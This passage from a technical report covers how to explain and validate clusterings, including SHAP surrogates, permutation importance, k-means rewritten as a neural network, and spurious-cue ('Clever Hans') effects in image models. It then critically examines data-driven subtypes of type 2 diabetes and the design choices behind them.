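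K-means summarises the data, the classifier learns to predict the k-means clusters, and SHAP explains the classifier's predictions, so an error at any of these steps can make the final explanation wrong. The classifier can reach 99 per cent accuracy because the boundaries between clusters are easy to learn, even if the groups do not exist outside the model.

The classifier may also reproduce the groups using a different rule from the clustering algorithm's. In the earlier example with two groups, k-means put an applicant in the second group if twice her income plus her debts exceeded 95 thousand dollars. Suppose that debts in the bank's records always equal half of income minus 5 thousand. A classifier can then match k-means perfectly by putting applicants in the second group if their income exceeds 40 thousand. SHAP would correctly show that debts have no effect on the classifier, and the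 bank might wrongly conclude that they have no effect on the groups. If a new applicant earns 38 thousand and owes 25 thousand, k-means puts her in the second group, because 2 × 38 + 25 = 101, but the classifier puts her in the first.

Rudin's objection to surrogate models applies here too, but the bank has the cluster centres. It can therefore invent applicants with unusual combinations of income and debts and check whether the classifier still agrees with k-means. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, warn that a generic classifier may use an irrelevant cue that the clustering does not use, or miss an irrelevant cue that the clustering does use. The explanation would make the clustering look worse than it is in the first case and better in the second.

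SHAP adds another gap between the explanation and the clustering, because it explains the classifier's probability and k-means doesn't produce probabilities. The classifier could give a probability close to 1 to both an applicant near the centre of a group and one near its edge, even though k-means only just assigned the second applicant to that group.

### Patterns planted in synthetic clusters

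Connor and colleagues tested explanation tools on clusters in which they had planted patterns. Each of their 120 datasets represented a single cluster of 500 points with between 10 and 100 features. They started with independent random values for every feature, then picked two to four features and changed 80 per cent of the points to fit a pattern. Medical experts helped to define the patterns. In some, the chosen features were all high or all low, or rose and fell together. In a "switch" pattern, about half the points had high values and the rest had low ones.

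They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to distinguish each pattern from the others. To measure a feature's importance, they shuffled its values and recorded how much worse the forest's predictions became. They also tried LIME and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA needs no classifier and finds the weighted combinations of features that vary most.

The table gives some of the results, each averaged over ten datasets. "Found" is the share of the planted features that ranked at the top. "Gap" is the lowest importance among the planted features minus the highest among the other features, so a negative gap means at least one irrelevant feature outranked a planted one.

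| Planted pattern | Forest: found | Forest: gap | PCA: found | PCA: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features high | 1.00 | 0.305 | 0.80 | 0.089 |
| 2 features low | 0.95 | 0.138 | 0.05 | −0.274 |
| 2 features rise together | 0.95 | 0.060 | 1.00 | 0.442 |
| 3 features low | 1.00 | 0.013 | 0.27 | −0.223 |
| 4 features rise together | 0.93 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.397 |
| 2 features high, 2 low | 0.88 | 0.001 | 0.53 | −0.150 |
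| 4 features switch | 0.88 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 0.328 |

The forest found most of the planted features every time, even among 100 features. But the score depends on the analyst knowing how many features to look for. With four planted features, the gap between them and the noise was too small for an analyst without this knowledge to tell them apart.

PCA did very well when features rose together and very badly when they were low. In the ten datasets with two low features, it found only one of the 20 planted features. PCA depends only on how features vary, so a low pattern that exactly mirrored a high one would get the same score. The difference therefore probably comes from how the experimenters planted the two patterns, and it may not hold for real data.

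LIME also picked out the right features, but its rules could mislead. For two features that rise together, its two strongest rules were that each feature is low. It gave rules of the same form for two features that move in opposite directions, and for two that really are low. Features that move in opposite directions are seldom low at the same time, so a reader who combined the rules would get the pattern wrong.

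None of the tools described how features were related. A list that names income and debts as important could fit applicants with high incomes and high debts, or applicants whose debts rise with their incomes. The comparison didn't include SHAP, but SHAP also gives each feature a separate number, so it probably has the same weakness. Connor and colleagues used only synthetic data with one planted pattern in each cluster, so real clusters could easily be harder to describe.

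### Shuffling features without a second model

Scholbeck, Funk and Casalicchio (2022), in *Algorithm-Agnostic Interpretations for Clustering*, explain clusters without a classifier. They shuffle one feature's values among the points, reassign every point to the existing clusters, and measure how closely the new assignments match the old ones. Low agreement means the feature matters. The method works with any clustering algorithm, such as k-means, that can assign a new point to an existing cluster.

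Earlier researchers measured the share of points that changed cluster, but a large cluster can dominate this measure. Scholbeck and colleagues simulated one cluster of 60 points and three of 20 each. By the earlier measure, two features appeared equally important, with agreement of 0.58 after either was shuffled. When every cluster had equal weight, agreement was 0.43 for the first feature and 0.64 for the second, so the first mattered more.

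Even a fair average score can hide differences between clusters. In another simulation with three clusters, the two features had similar overall scores. Shuffling the first reduced agreement to 0.24 for one cluster, while shuffling the second left that cluster unchanged. For another cluster, the second feature was much more important. The bank would therefore learn more from ranking the features separately for each cluster.

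Scholbeck and colleagues also replace a feature's value with a series of other values, for one point or for all points, and plot how the cluster assignments change. The bank could use this to find the level of debt at which an applicant would move to another group.

Because the clustering itself makes the new assignments, the explanation can't deviate from it as a classifier can. However, changing one feature at a time can miss features that act together. Suppose two groups have centres at (30, 10) and (50, 20), where the numbers are income and debt in thousands of dollars. An applicant is closer to the second centre when twice her income plus her debt is above 95, so an applicant who earns 50 and owes 40 belongs to the second group. She would stay there if only her income fell to 30, which gives 100, or if only her debt fell to 10, which gives 110. She would change groups if both fell, but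 a test of single changes would suggest that neither feature matters.

The method also explains only the clusters that already exist. If the bank removed debts from its data and ran k-means again, the groups might be quite different, and reassignment cannot predict them. Scholbeck and colleagues used breast cancer data with 569 cases and 30 features to check how much this matters. A new clustering with only the four most important features matched the diagnoses in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent for all 30 features and 52 per cent for the four least important. This is good evidence that the ranking was useful. An analyst with unlabelled data wouldn't have diagnoses to check against, but could compare the new groups with the old ones.

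### K-means as a two-layer network

In their 2019 paper, Kauffmann and colleagues explain k-means by rewriting it exactly as a small neural network, without any training. They define the evidence that a point $\mathbf{x}$ belongs to cluster $c$ as

$$f_c(\mathbf{x})=\min_{k\neq c}\left(\lVert\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}^{k}\rVert^2-\lVert\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}^{c}\rVert^2\right)$$

This is the squared distance to a rival centre minus the squared distance to the cluster's own centre, for whichever rival makes the difference smallest. The evidence is positive exactly when k-means assigns the point to cluster $c$. The squared features cancel, so the difference for each rival is a weighted sum:

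$$h_k=2(\boldsymbol{\mu}^{c}-\boldsymbol{\mu}^{k})\cdot\mathbf{x}+\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}^{k}\rVert^2-\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}^{c}\rVert^2$$

The network's first layer computes $h_k$ for every rival, and its second layer outputs the smallest. *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022), which applies the method to stock market data, notes that one such network tests for membership in only one cluster. Five clusters therefore require five networks.

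Take the centres (0, 0) and (4, 3) and the point (1, 0) again. The squared distance to the rival centre is 9 + 9 = 18 and the squared distance to the point's own centre is 1, so the evidence is 17. To divide it between the features, Kauffmann and colleagues measure the point from the midpoint between the centres, (2, 1.5). The weights are −8 and −6, so the contributions are

$$(1-2)\times(-8)=8\qquad\text{and}\qquad(0-1.5)\times(-6)=9$$

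The second feature contributes more, even though its value is 0, because the rival centre is 3 units away on that feature. Similarly, something missing from a picture can be evidence. In the first version of the paper, Kauffmann and colleagues applied the method to handwritten digits. For a 3, much of the evidence came from two empty areas at its left edge, because filling them in would have turned it into an 8.

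One can get the 8 and the 9 without a network by subtracting the squared distances feature by feature. The first feature gives (1 − 4)² − (1 − 0)² = 8 and the second gives (0 − 3)² − (0 − 0)² = 9. K-means with a few meaningful features is therefore already decomposable in Lipton's sense. For the applicant with an income of 50 and debts of 40, income contributes 400 to the evidence and debts contribute 500, although changing one feature at a time had suggested that neither mattered.

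With two clusters, these contributions are also the Shapley values if the baseline is the midpoint, and they show why a point is in this cluster and not the other. If we instead measure the point (1, 0) from its own centre, where the evidence is 25, the first feature contributes −8 and the second contributes nothing. These values are also correct, but they show how the point differs from a typical member of its cluster.

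The division becomes less clear-cut with more clusters. Suppose there is a third centre at (0, 5). The difference in squared distances for this rival is 25, all from the second feature. The evidence is still 17, since (4, 3) is the closer rival. Kauffmann and colleagues share the evidence among all the rivals so that the explanation doesn't jump when the closest rival changes. Each rival's share is proportional to $e^{-\beta h_k}$, which favours close rivals. If $\beta=0.1$, the first feature's contribution falls from 8 to about 5.5 and the second's rises to about 11.5. If $\beta=0$, the evidence is split equally among the rivals and the contributions are 4 and 13. K-means has no $\beta$, so its value is a design choice in the explanation. Kauffmann and colleagues set it to 1 divided by the average evidence in the data.

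### When the features have no meaning

Analysts often cluster pictures and texts by first converting them into numbers with a neural network. K-means still divides the evidence for each cluster assignment exactly among those numbers, but the clustering is not decomposable, because the numbers mean as little to a reader as they did in a threshold tree. Sparse autoencoders, which this report discusses again with language models, are one attempt to turn such numbers into meaningful features.

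Kauffmann and colleagues instead trace the evidence back to the original words or pixels. This was fairly easy for messages from 20 mailing lists, because they represented each message by averaging the numbers for its words. Each word therefore has its own share of the evidence. They used kernel k-means, a version of k-means that can find curved clusters, which they also rewrite as a network.

The clusters matched the mailing lists only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.32. The word-level explanations made some of the disagreements look reasonable. For example, two messages from different lists were in the same cluster because of "version" and related words such as "DOS" and "windows". Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the clusters are better than the score suggests. That may be true, but the few selected messages they show can't establish it for the whole clustering.

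Clusters of images are harder to explain because the network that converts the images has many nonlinear layers. Kauffmann and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the evidence backwards one layer at a time by fixed rules until it reaches the pixels. Changing the rules would change which pixels are highlighted, so the explanation no longer follows from the clustering alone.

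To test their explanations without labels, they start from an empty point and add its features in order of claimed importance. A good explanation should bring the point into its cluster quickly, which they score from 0 to 100. On a set of wine measurements with six clusters, their method scored 87.2, subtracting squared distances to the nearest rival scored 85.1, and a random order scored 78.4. The method also did best on most of the image clusterings. With one network and 1,000 clusters, however, it scored 23.4, barely above the 23.0 for a random order. A different setting in the backward rules fixed this, but an analyst would not have known about the problem without running the test.

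### Right groups for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintentional cues from its handler, such as changes in posture. Researchers use the name for models that give right answers by relying on an irrelevant cue.

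Researchers had mostly studied this effect in supervised learning. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for it in systems trained without task labels. Some of these systems produce the kind of representation that analysts cluster, though the researchers didn't test a clustering algorithm. They used BiLRP, an existing extension of LRP, to explain why such a system treats two pictures as similar. BiLRP divides the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each picture.

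PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because the images had text printed on them. The general image model CLIP matched garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the picture. Two other image models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people in pictures of fish rather than the fish. Detectors of manufacturing defects relied partly on very fine image detail unrelated to the defects.

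The table shows how well the systems did on ordinary test data and on data where the cue no longer helped. For the pictures, it gives the accuracy of a classifier built on the system's representation. For defects, it gives F1 scores, which account for both missed defects and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

| System and task | Irrelevant cue | Ordinary data | Cue no longer helps | Both after correction |
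|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP, COVID-19 | Printed text | 88.6% | 75.2% | Not tested |
| CLIP, trucks | Logos | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.2% and 85.0% |
| SimCLR, fish | People | 82.2% | 78.6% | Not tested |
| Barlow Twins, fish | People | 83.1% | 75.6% | Not tested |
| D2Neighbors, defects | Fine detail | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 and 0.93 |
| PatchCore, defects | Fine detail | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 and 0.96 |

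Like k-means, D2Neighbors relies on distance. It flags a picture whose pixels are far from those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. The share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent after the experimenters switched to a method of shrinking the pictures that improved their quality but smoothed away fine detail.

To correct CLIP, the experimenters removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. To correct the defect detectors, they blurred the pictures first. Both corrections almost eliminated the drop without reducing performance on ordinary data. But the experimenters had to know the cue before they could remove it, and they tested each corrected system only against that cue, so other cues could remain.

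Some of the evidence is also thin. In PubMedCLIP's most alarming result, the classifier built on it diagnosed COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the COVID-negative X-rays from one source, but the test set had only 25 of these, so it made ten mistakes. Even with a logo on every picture, CLIP was as accurate on trucks as Barlow Twins and more accurate than SimCLR, so its reliance on logos didn't make it a poor choice for that task.

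Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these cues less to the data than to the way the systems learn. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, so reading text in a picture helps. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough to tell. Design transparency helps here because someone who knew the training task could guess which cues to look for, then use the explanations to check whether the system uses them.

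### Checking an explanation without correct labels

Adding features in order of importance and measuring a classifier's agreement with k-means both test whether an explanation matches the clustering. An explanation can pass both tests perfectly even if the clustering has grouped X-rays by the text printed on them. Detecting that problem requires information from outside the clustering.

Records of where the data came from can help explain clusters. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined models that convert images of tissue into numbers. It found that images clustered more strongly by medical centre than by tissue or cancer type. Cancer type outweighed medical centre among an image's 50 nearest neighbours in only one model. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues later tested 20 such models and found none fully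 robust. Correcting both the colours of the images and the models' numbers didn't remove the drop in performance between centres. An analyst who clustered such images to look for new types of cancer could easily find groups that reflect hospitals instead, but could detect this without any diagnoses by checking which hospital supplied each image.

Such records help only with cues that somebody wrote down. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory routines among the differences between centres, and a dataset may not record all of them. Explanations that point to regions of a picture can help, because a person may notice printed text that nobody recorded. Kauffmann and colleagues found the text on the X-rays without using the records of where each picture came from.

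When an analyst suspects that a cue affects the clustering, the most direct test is to change only that cue. The analyst could remove the text from each X-ray, or add a logo to each truck, and count how many images move to another cluster. This needs no labels and tests the clustering itself instead of a surrogate. However, changing a cue without altering anything else is easy for a logo but hard for the effects of surgical technique.

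The test can show that a cue affects the clusters, but a person still has to decide whether it should. Grouping tissue by hospital is a mistake if the aim is to find types of cancer, but a laboratory looking for inconsistent staining could use the same clusters.

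## Design choices and random starts in clustering: subgroups of type 2 diabetes

An analyst wants to divide four people into two groups. There is one person for each combination of two ages, 30 and 60, and two yearly incomes, 20 and 40 thousand dollars. With income in thousands, a split by age leaves everyone 10 units from the centre of their group, so the k-means objective, the sum of squared distances to the group centres, is 4 × 10² = 400. A split by income leaves everyone 15 units away, which gives 4 × 15² = 900. The split by age is the best possible, but the standard algorithm can still return the split by income if it starts from poorly chosen centres.

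If the analyst records income in hundreds of dollars instead, the clustering error is 40,000 for the split by age and still 900 for the split by income, which is now the best split. A better search can correct a bad start, but it can't show whether the analyst chose the right unit, because that is a design choice. A threshold tree can't show this either, since it can describe either split perfectly with a single question about age or income.

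### How k-means gets stuck

The standard algorithm is Lloyd's, which alternately reassigns people and moves the centres until nobody changes group. No step can increase the total squared distance between people and their group's centre, so the algorithm always stops, but not always at the smallest possible total.

Suppose the algorithm starts with the two 30-year-olds as centres, at (30, 20) and (30, 40). The 60-year-old who earns 20 thousand is at a squared distance of 900 from the first centre and 1,300 from the second, so she joins the 30-year-old with the same income, and the other 60-year-old does the same. The centres move to (45, 20) and (45, 40). Everyone is already grouped with the nearest centre, so the algorithm stops. The squared distances from each person to their centre then add up to 900.

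The usual remedy is to run the algorithm many times from randomly chosen people and keep the result that scores best on the clustering objective. In two of the six possible starting pairs, both people are the same age, so a random start fails one time in three. The chance that ten random starts all fail is about 1 in 59,000.

The k-means++ method chooses the starts more carefully. It picks the first centre at random, then picks each later one with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre so far. Here the other three people are at squared distances of 400, 900 and 1,300 from the first. The probability of making the bad choice, the person at 400, is 400/2,600, or about 15 per cent. If the analyst also records the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices, other people can repeat the run.

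### What the analyst decides beforehand

Analysts often avoid the problem of units by standardising, which means shifting and rescaling each feature so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Recording income in hundreds then makes no difference. But standardising is also a choice, because it makes a typical difference in age count exactly as much as a typical difference in income. For the four people, it produces a tie:

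| Income measured in | Cost of split by age | Cost of split by income |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of dollars | 400 | 900 |
| Hundreds of dollars | 40,000 | 900 |
| Standard deviations (age also standardised) | 4 | 4 |

With a tie, the starting centres decide which grouping the analyst sees, and extra starts can't settle the matter.

The choice of features can break the tie between splitting by age and splitting by income. If the analyst adds monthly pay, which is yearly income divided by twelve, and standardises it too, the split by age has an error of 8 and the split by income still has an error of 4. Including two measures of nearly the same thing roughly doubles its weight.

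The analyst must also choose a distance measure and a clustering method. Straight-line distance compares the sizes of people's measurements, while correlation-based distance compares their patterns of highs and lows. K-means is designed to find compact groups around centres. Hierarchical clustering repeatedly merges the closest groups, and DBSCAN groups points in crowded regions and can leave isolated points ungrouped.

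Since the cost can't settle the number of groups, $k$, analysts need another guide, and a common one is the silhouette width. It compares a point's average distance $a$ to the rest of its own group with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A silhouette width near 1 means the point fits its group well, and a negative value means it is closer to another group. With income in thousands, the average is 0.39 for the split by age and −0.07 for the split by income. However, the silhouette width uses the same distances as the clustering, so the split by income scores higher once the analyst expresses income in hundreds.

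### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

It would be convenient if theory singled out one method as correct. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method for turning distances into groups can satisfy three simple conditions at once:

- *Scale-invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
- *Richness*: every possible grouping of the points is the answer for some set of distances.
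- *Consistency*: if we shrink distances within the groups the method found and stretch distances between them, it finds the same groups again.

The proof starts with richness, which implies that some set of distances makes the method put every point in its own group. Every distance is then a distance between groups, so by consistency the method must give the same answer for any set of distances that are all at least as large. Multiplying any set of distances by a big enough number makes them that large, and by scale-invariance this doesn't change the answer. The method would therefore put every point in its own group whatever the data, which contradicts richness.

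Some clusterings are still better than others under the theorem. An analyst has to give up at least one condition, but may have a good reason for choosing a particular one. K-means with $k$ fixed at five lacks richness because it can never return four groups or six, but a bank with five loan products may not need any other number. Theorists have since weakened the consistency condition and found methods that satisfy the new set of conditions, including k-means when the data has well-separated clusters.

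The theorem also doesn't cover much of what an analyst decides, because it starts from distances that someone has already chosen. Recording income in hundreds stretches some distances more than others, so it isn't a change of scale in Kleinberg's sense.

### Five clusters of adult diabetes

Doctors diagnose diabetes from high blood sugar and classify most adult cases as type 2, although these patients differ greatly. Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues (2018), in *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes*, looked for subgroups among newly diagnosed patients in Scania, in southern Sweden. They had complete data for 8,980 of the 13,720 adults on the register, and used six variables:

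- antibodies called GADA, a sign that the immune system is attacking the cells that make insulin
- age at diagnosis
- body mass index (BMI)
- HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months
- HOMA2-B, an estimate of how well those cells are working
- HOMA2-IR, an estimate of how strongly the body resists insulin.

They found five clusters.

| Cluster | Share of patients | Typical features |
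|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | 6.4% | GADA present, young, little insulin |
| Severe insulin-deficient | 17.5% | No GADA, otherwise similar |
| Severe insulin-resistant | 15.3% | High BMI, strong resistance to insulin |
| Mild obesity-related | 21.6% | High BMI without strong resistance |
| Mild age-related | 39.1% | Older, with modest abnormalities |

After adjustment for age and sex, patients in the insulin-resistant cluster were more than three times as likely as those in the age-related cluster to develop moderately severe kidney disease. Early eye damage was more common in the insulin-deficient cluster. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggested that such clusters might eventually help doctors target treatment, but wrote that they could not yet claim the clusters had different causes or were the best way to classify diabetes.

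The article is fairly open about its methods. This table classifies the design choices by whether the main article gives a reason for them, though the online appendix may give more reasons.

| Choice | What the article reports | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Chosen to reflect how diabetes develops and because clinics can easily collect them | Justified |
| Men and women | Clustered separately because the variables differ by sex, and to allow a check of one against the other | Justified |
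| GADA-positive patients | Left out of k-means because it can't handle yes-or-no variables | Justified |
| Number of clusters | Five, from silhouette width in a first method (TwoStep); then $k=4$ for the GADA-negative patients | Justified, but unclear |
| Scaling | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Merely stated |
| Outliers | 42 patients removed for values over 5 standard deviations from the mean | Merely stated |
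| Methods and distances | TwoStep with a log-likelihood distance, checked with k-means | Merely stated |
| Starts | 100 runs of k-means | Merely stated |
| Random seed | Nothing | Missing |
| Results with other scalings or features | Nothing | Missing |

The reason for choosing five clusters is unclear because the article reports that five gave the "minimum silhouette width". This is presumably a slip for "maximum", since higher values are better. A hundred starts should compensate for most bad ones, so the missing seed probably matters little. The missing comparison with other scalings and features matters much more, because without it readers can't tell whether the same five clusters would still appear.

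### Why stable clusters may not be real groups

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested the clusters' stability by resampling the patients 2,000 times and comparing the new clusters with the originals. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patients in both versions of a cluster divided by the number in either. It averaged over 0.8 for every cluster, above the usual stability threshold of 0.75.

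This shows that the clusters don't depend on a few patients, but stable clusters can also appear in data that has no groups. If people are spread evenly over a long rectangle, k-means with two clusters will split it near the middle almost every time. Harrell (2024), in *The Burden of Demonstrating Statistical Validity of Clusters*, recommends letting the number of clusters vary between resamples and reporting how often each number is chosen. The Swedish article doesn't report such a test.

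Other populations produced different numbers of stable clusters. *Clinical variable-based cluster analysis identifies novel subgroups with a distinct genetic signature* reports three clusters in 687 Asian patients, chosen by a vote among 26 indices, all with Jaccard similarities above 0.86. *Subtyping of type 2 diabetes from a large Middle Eastern biobank* reports four in Qatar, also chosen by a vote, with a similarity of 0.93. Both numbers could be right for the patients studied, but stability evidently doesn't identify one number of clusters for every population.

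Ahlqvist and colleagues found similar clusters in three more Scandinavian cohorts, and *Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes*, a systematic review, counts 22 studies that identified the four non-autoimmune subtypes. Many replications, however, were bound to find four clusters. Some assigned new patients to the nearest cluster centre from the Swedish data, and others ran k-means again with $k$ fixed at four. *Exploratory Analysis of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus Metabolic Phenotypes* states that it fixed $k$ because it aimed to explore the original groups, not to look for new ones. That is a good reason, but it means the result isn't evidence that four is the right number of clusters.

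*Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (Mori, Herder and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Varghese and colleagues, in which only 18 of 43 studies did not fix the number of clusters in advance. Only 7 of those 18 found the four Swedish subtypes. A Danish team, for instance, found three using the same method and variables. The count somewhat understates the support for the Swedish clusters, because four of the 18 studies lacked the HOMA2 measures, which seem to be essential for finding the insulin-resistant group.

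Aoki and colleagues posed the most direct challenge by simulating patients with no subgroups, while keeping the correlations between variables measured in a drug trial. For example, patients diagnosed at an older age tended to have lower HbA1c. K-means still produced the four named subtypes. *Assessing reproducibility and utility of clustering of patients with type 2 diabetes*, which analyses the real trial data, explains that the analysts set $k=4$ because they expected to find those four.

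Mori and colleagues note that the trial's patients had had diabetes for almost nine years on average and also had heart disease, so the correlations between their measurements may not match those in newly diagnosed patients. The simulation shows that finding clusters with the familiar profiles is weak evidence for real subgroups, because correlated measurements can be enough to produce those profiles. It doesn't prove that real subgroups are absent.

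Different rates of kidney disease don't settle the question either. If risk rises smoothly with insulin resistance, any cluster of highly resistant patients will have more kidney disease, even without a natural boundary around it. The genetic evidence is stronger, since a variant of the gene TCF7L2 was associated with three of the type 2 clusters but not with the insulin-resistant one. A gradual difference might explain this too, because if the variant mainly reduces insulin secretion, it should be less common among patients selected for producing plenty of insulin.

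### Clusters against simple measurements

Clusters could be useful to doctors even without natural boundaries. Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, tested this with data from ADOPT, a trial that had randomly assigned patients to one of three drugs. They repeated the Swedish procedure on 4,003 patients, got similar clusters, and then compared the clusters with ordinary clinical measurements as predictors.

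The table gives either $R^2$, the share of variation explained, or the C-statistic. Like AUC, the C-statistic measures how well a model ranks patients, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Outcome | Measure | Clusters | Simple measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening blood sugar | $R^2$ | 0.08 | 0.09 (age at diagnosis) |
| Chronic kidney disease | C-statistic | 0.58 | 0.90 (initial kidney function) |
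| Protein in the urine | C-statistic | 0.52 | 0.74 (initial level) |
| Response to metformin | $R^2$ | 0.15 | 0.35 (four measurements) |
| Response to a sulfonylurea | $R^2$ | 0.20 | 0.33 (four measurements) |
| Response to a thiazolidinedione | $R^2$ | 0.17 | 0.32 (four measurements) |

The kidney comparison is a little unfair to the clusters, which were made without data on kidney function. Doctors define chronic kidney disease by a threshold of kidney function, so patients who start just above the threshold need only a small decline to cross it. The drug comparison is fairer, because the four measurements were sex, age at diagnosis, BMI and HbA1c, all of which were also used in the clustering. Assigning a patient to a cluster discards much of that information, because it treats someone near the edge exactly like someone at the centre.

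Dennis and colleagues also tested drug recommendations in a second trial, RECORD, by comparing patients who had happened to receive a recommended drug with those who had not. When the recommendations were based on the clusters, HbA1c over three years was 1.8 mmol/mol lower in the patients who had received a recommended drug. When they were based on the four measurements, it was 3.9 mmol/mol lower.

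Ahlqvist, Tuomi and Groop (2019) objected in *Clusters provide a better holistic view of type 2 diabetes* that the trials had excluded many of the sickest patients. The same entry rules would have removed 90 per cent of the insulin-deficient cluster in Scania and half of the insulin-resistant one. They also argued that the clusters give insight into the causes of the disease, which a model that predicts one outcome does not. In their reply, Dennis and colleagues accepted this and concluded that both approaches have a role, but they still preferred individual measurements for choosing treatment.

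One objection concerned scaling. Dennis and colleagues had found that only 58 per cent of ADOPT patients belonged to the same cluster whether they used the Swedish centres or the trial's own. Ahlqvist, Tuomi and Groop warned against comparing standardised data with centres from another population without allowing for differences in mean and spread. Suppose a patient has an HbA1c of 70. In a population with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, her standardised value is 0.5. In a trial with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 10, it is 1.5. She could therefore move towards the insulin-deficient cluster even though her HbA1c is the same. If this explains part of the 42 per cent who changed cluster, the choice of scaling, which the original article mentions without giving a reason, has large effects on individual patients.

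### Patients near the boundaries

In *Recognising, quantifying and accounting for classification uncertainty in type 2 diabetes subtypes*, Mori, Zaharia and colleagues (2025) examined how certain these individual assignments were for 859 recently diagnosed patients in Germany. They converted each patient's distances from the four Swedish centres into probabilities, giving closer centres higher probabilities. The median probability of the assigned subtype was 48.8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under complete uncertainty. The exact figure depends on their conversion formula, but it suggests that many patients don't clearly belong to any subtype. When they gave uncertain patients less weight, the subtypes explained 31.5 per cent of the variation in predicted heart risk, up from 17.4 per cent.

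In their 2026 review, Mori and colleagues describe two women with the same age at diagnosis, HbA1c and HOMA2 values. One has a BMI of 30.0 and the other 30.5, which puts the first in the age-related subtype and the second in the obesity-related one. Patients can also change subtype over time, as almost a quarter of those in the German study did within five years. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold, including the one that defines diabetes, creates borderline cases.

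The review's writers know of only one trial designed to test whether the subtypes need different drugs. Dwibedi and colleagues gave two newer kinds of drug to 126 insulin-deficient and 113 insulin-resistant patients. One kind lowered blood sugar more than the other in both groups, by a similar margin. Initial HbA1c, however, did predict the size of that advantage. The trial lasted only six months and measured blood sugar, while supporters of the subtypes mostly hope to prevent heart and kidney disease.

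Dennis and colleagues have developed a model that uses nine routine measurements to choose between five kinds of drug. In British medical records, patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation had an HbA1c 5.0 to 5.3 mmol/mol lower than others, but in trials the benefit was only 1.9 to 2.4 mmol/mol. The trial patients' HbA1c was lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall. The 2026 review recommends using such models to choose treatment and subtypes to study causes. This division seems sensible because a subtype can suggest a mechanism worth investigating even if its boundary is arbitrary.

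### Running the analysis many ways

Changing the design choices while keeping the data the same shows how much those choices matter. Slieker, Donnelly and colleagues (2021), in *Replication and cross-validation of type 2 diabetes subtypes based on clinical variables*, reclustered patients from Scania using C-peptide, a marker of insulin production, and HDL cholesterol instead of the two HOMA2 measures. Their clustering split the mild age-related group in two. Even counting those two as one, about 18 per cent of the 5,375 patients changed cluster. The insulin-resistant cluster changed most, and only 464 of its 916 original members stayed together. This cluster had the high risk of kidney disease, so the choice of variables would affect which patients a doctor watched most closely.

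Both sets of variables are defensible, and so is the set that Khamis, Abdul and colleagues (2025) used in Dubai in *Appraisal of Clinical Explanatory Variables in Subtyping of Type 2 Diabetes*. They left out the HOMA measures because these are calculated from fasting glucose and insulin, which were already included. Using both would have given the same information extra weight, as with yearly and monthly income. They tried four combinations of variables on 586 patients, each time comparing a new clustering with the predictions of a model that had learned the clusters from other patients. Agreement on the adjusted Rand index was above 0.90 for the two severe type 2 clusters but only 0.42 to 0.63 for the age-related one.

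These findings conflict on the insulin-resistant cluster, which was the least stable in Scania and among the most stable in Dubai. One possible reason is that every combination of variables in Dubai included fasting insulin and glucose, from which the HOMA measures are calculated, whereas Slieker and colleagues had removed insulin resistance as a variable.

Analysts don't always publish the results of every alternative they try. *Machine learning based study for the classification of Type 2 diabetes mellitus* mentions that DBSCAN and hierarchical clustering gave meaningfully different clusters from k-means. It leaves those results out and continues with k-means, although the disagreement was important evidence about whether the clusters depended on the method.

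Even repeating a published analysis can give different groups. *Multiple kernel learning for integrative consensus clustering of 'omic datasets* (2019) describes an attempt to reproduce a clustering of 12 types of cancer. The groups based on proteins matched the originals perfectly (an adjusted Rand index of 1), but the index was only 0.333 for groups based on another kind of data, apparently the number of copies of each stretch of DNA.

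In *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test in astronomy, grouping stars by chemical composition to find common origins. Earlier teams had used different methods and found different numbers of clusters, so Chang and colleagues varied the chemical elements they included (7, 11 or 19), how they filled in missing values, whether and how they compressed the data, the clustering method, and the number of clusters (from 2 to 30).

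For each method and number of clusters, Chang and colleagues repeatedly drew two random samples of stars and prepared each in a randomly chosen way. They clustered both samples and measured how well the results agreed on the stars that were in both. The most stable result had two clusters, which mostly reproduced the known division between iron-rich and iron-poor stars. The next most stable was k-means with eight clusters, which they chose because they hoped to learn something new. They judged four of the eight clusters reliable enough to interpret. Others changed considerably depending on which elements they included or how they treated missing values.

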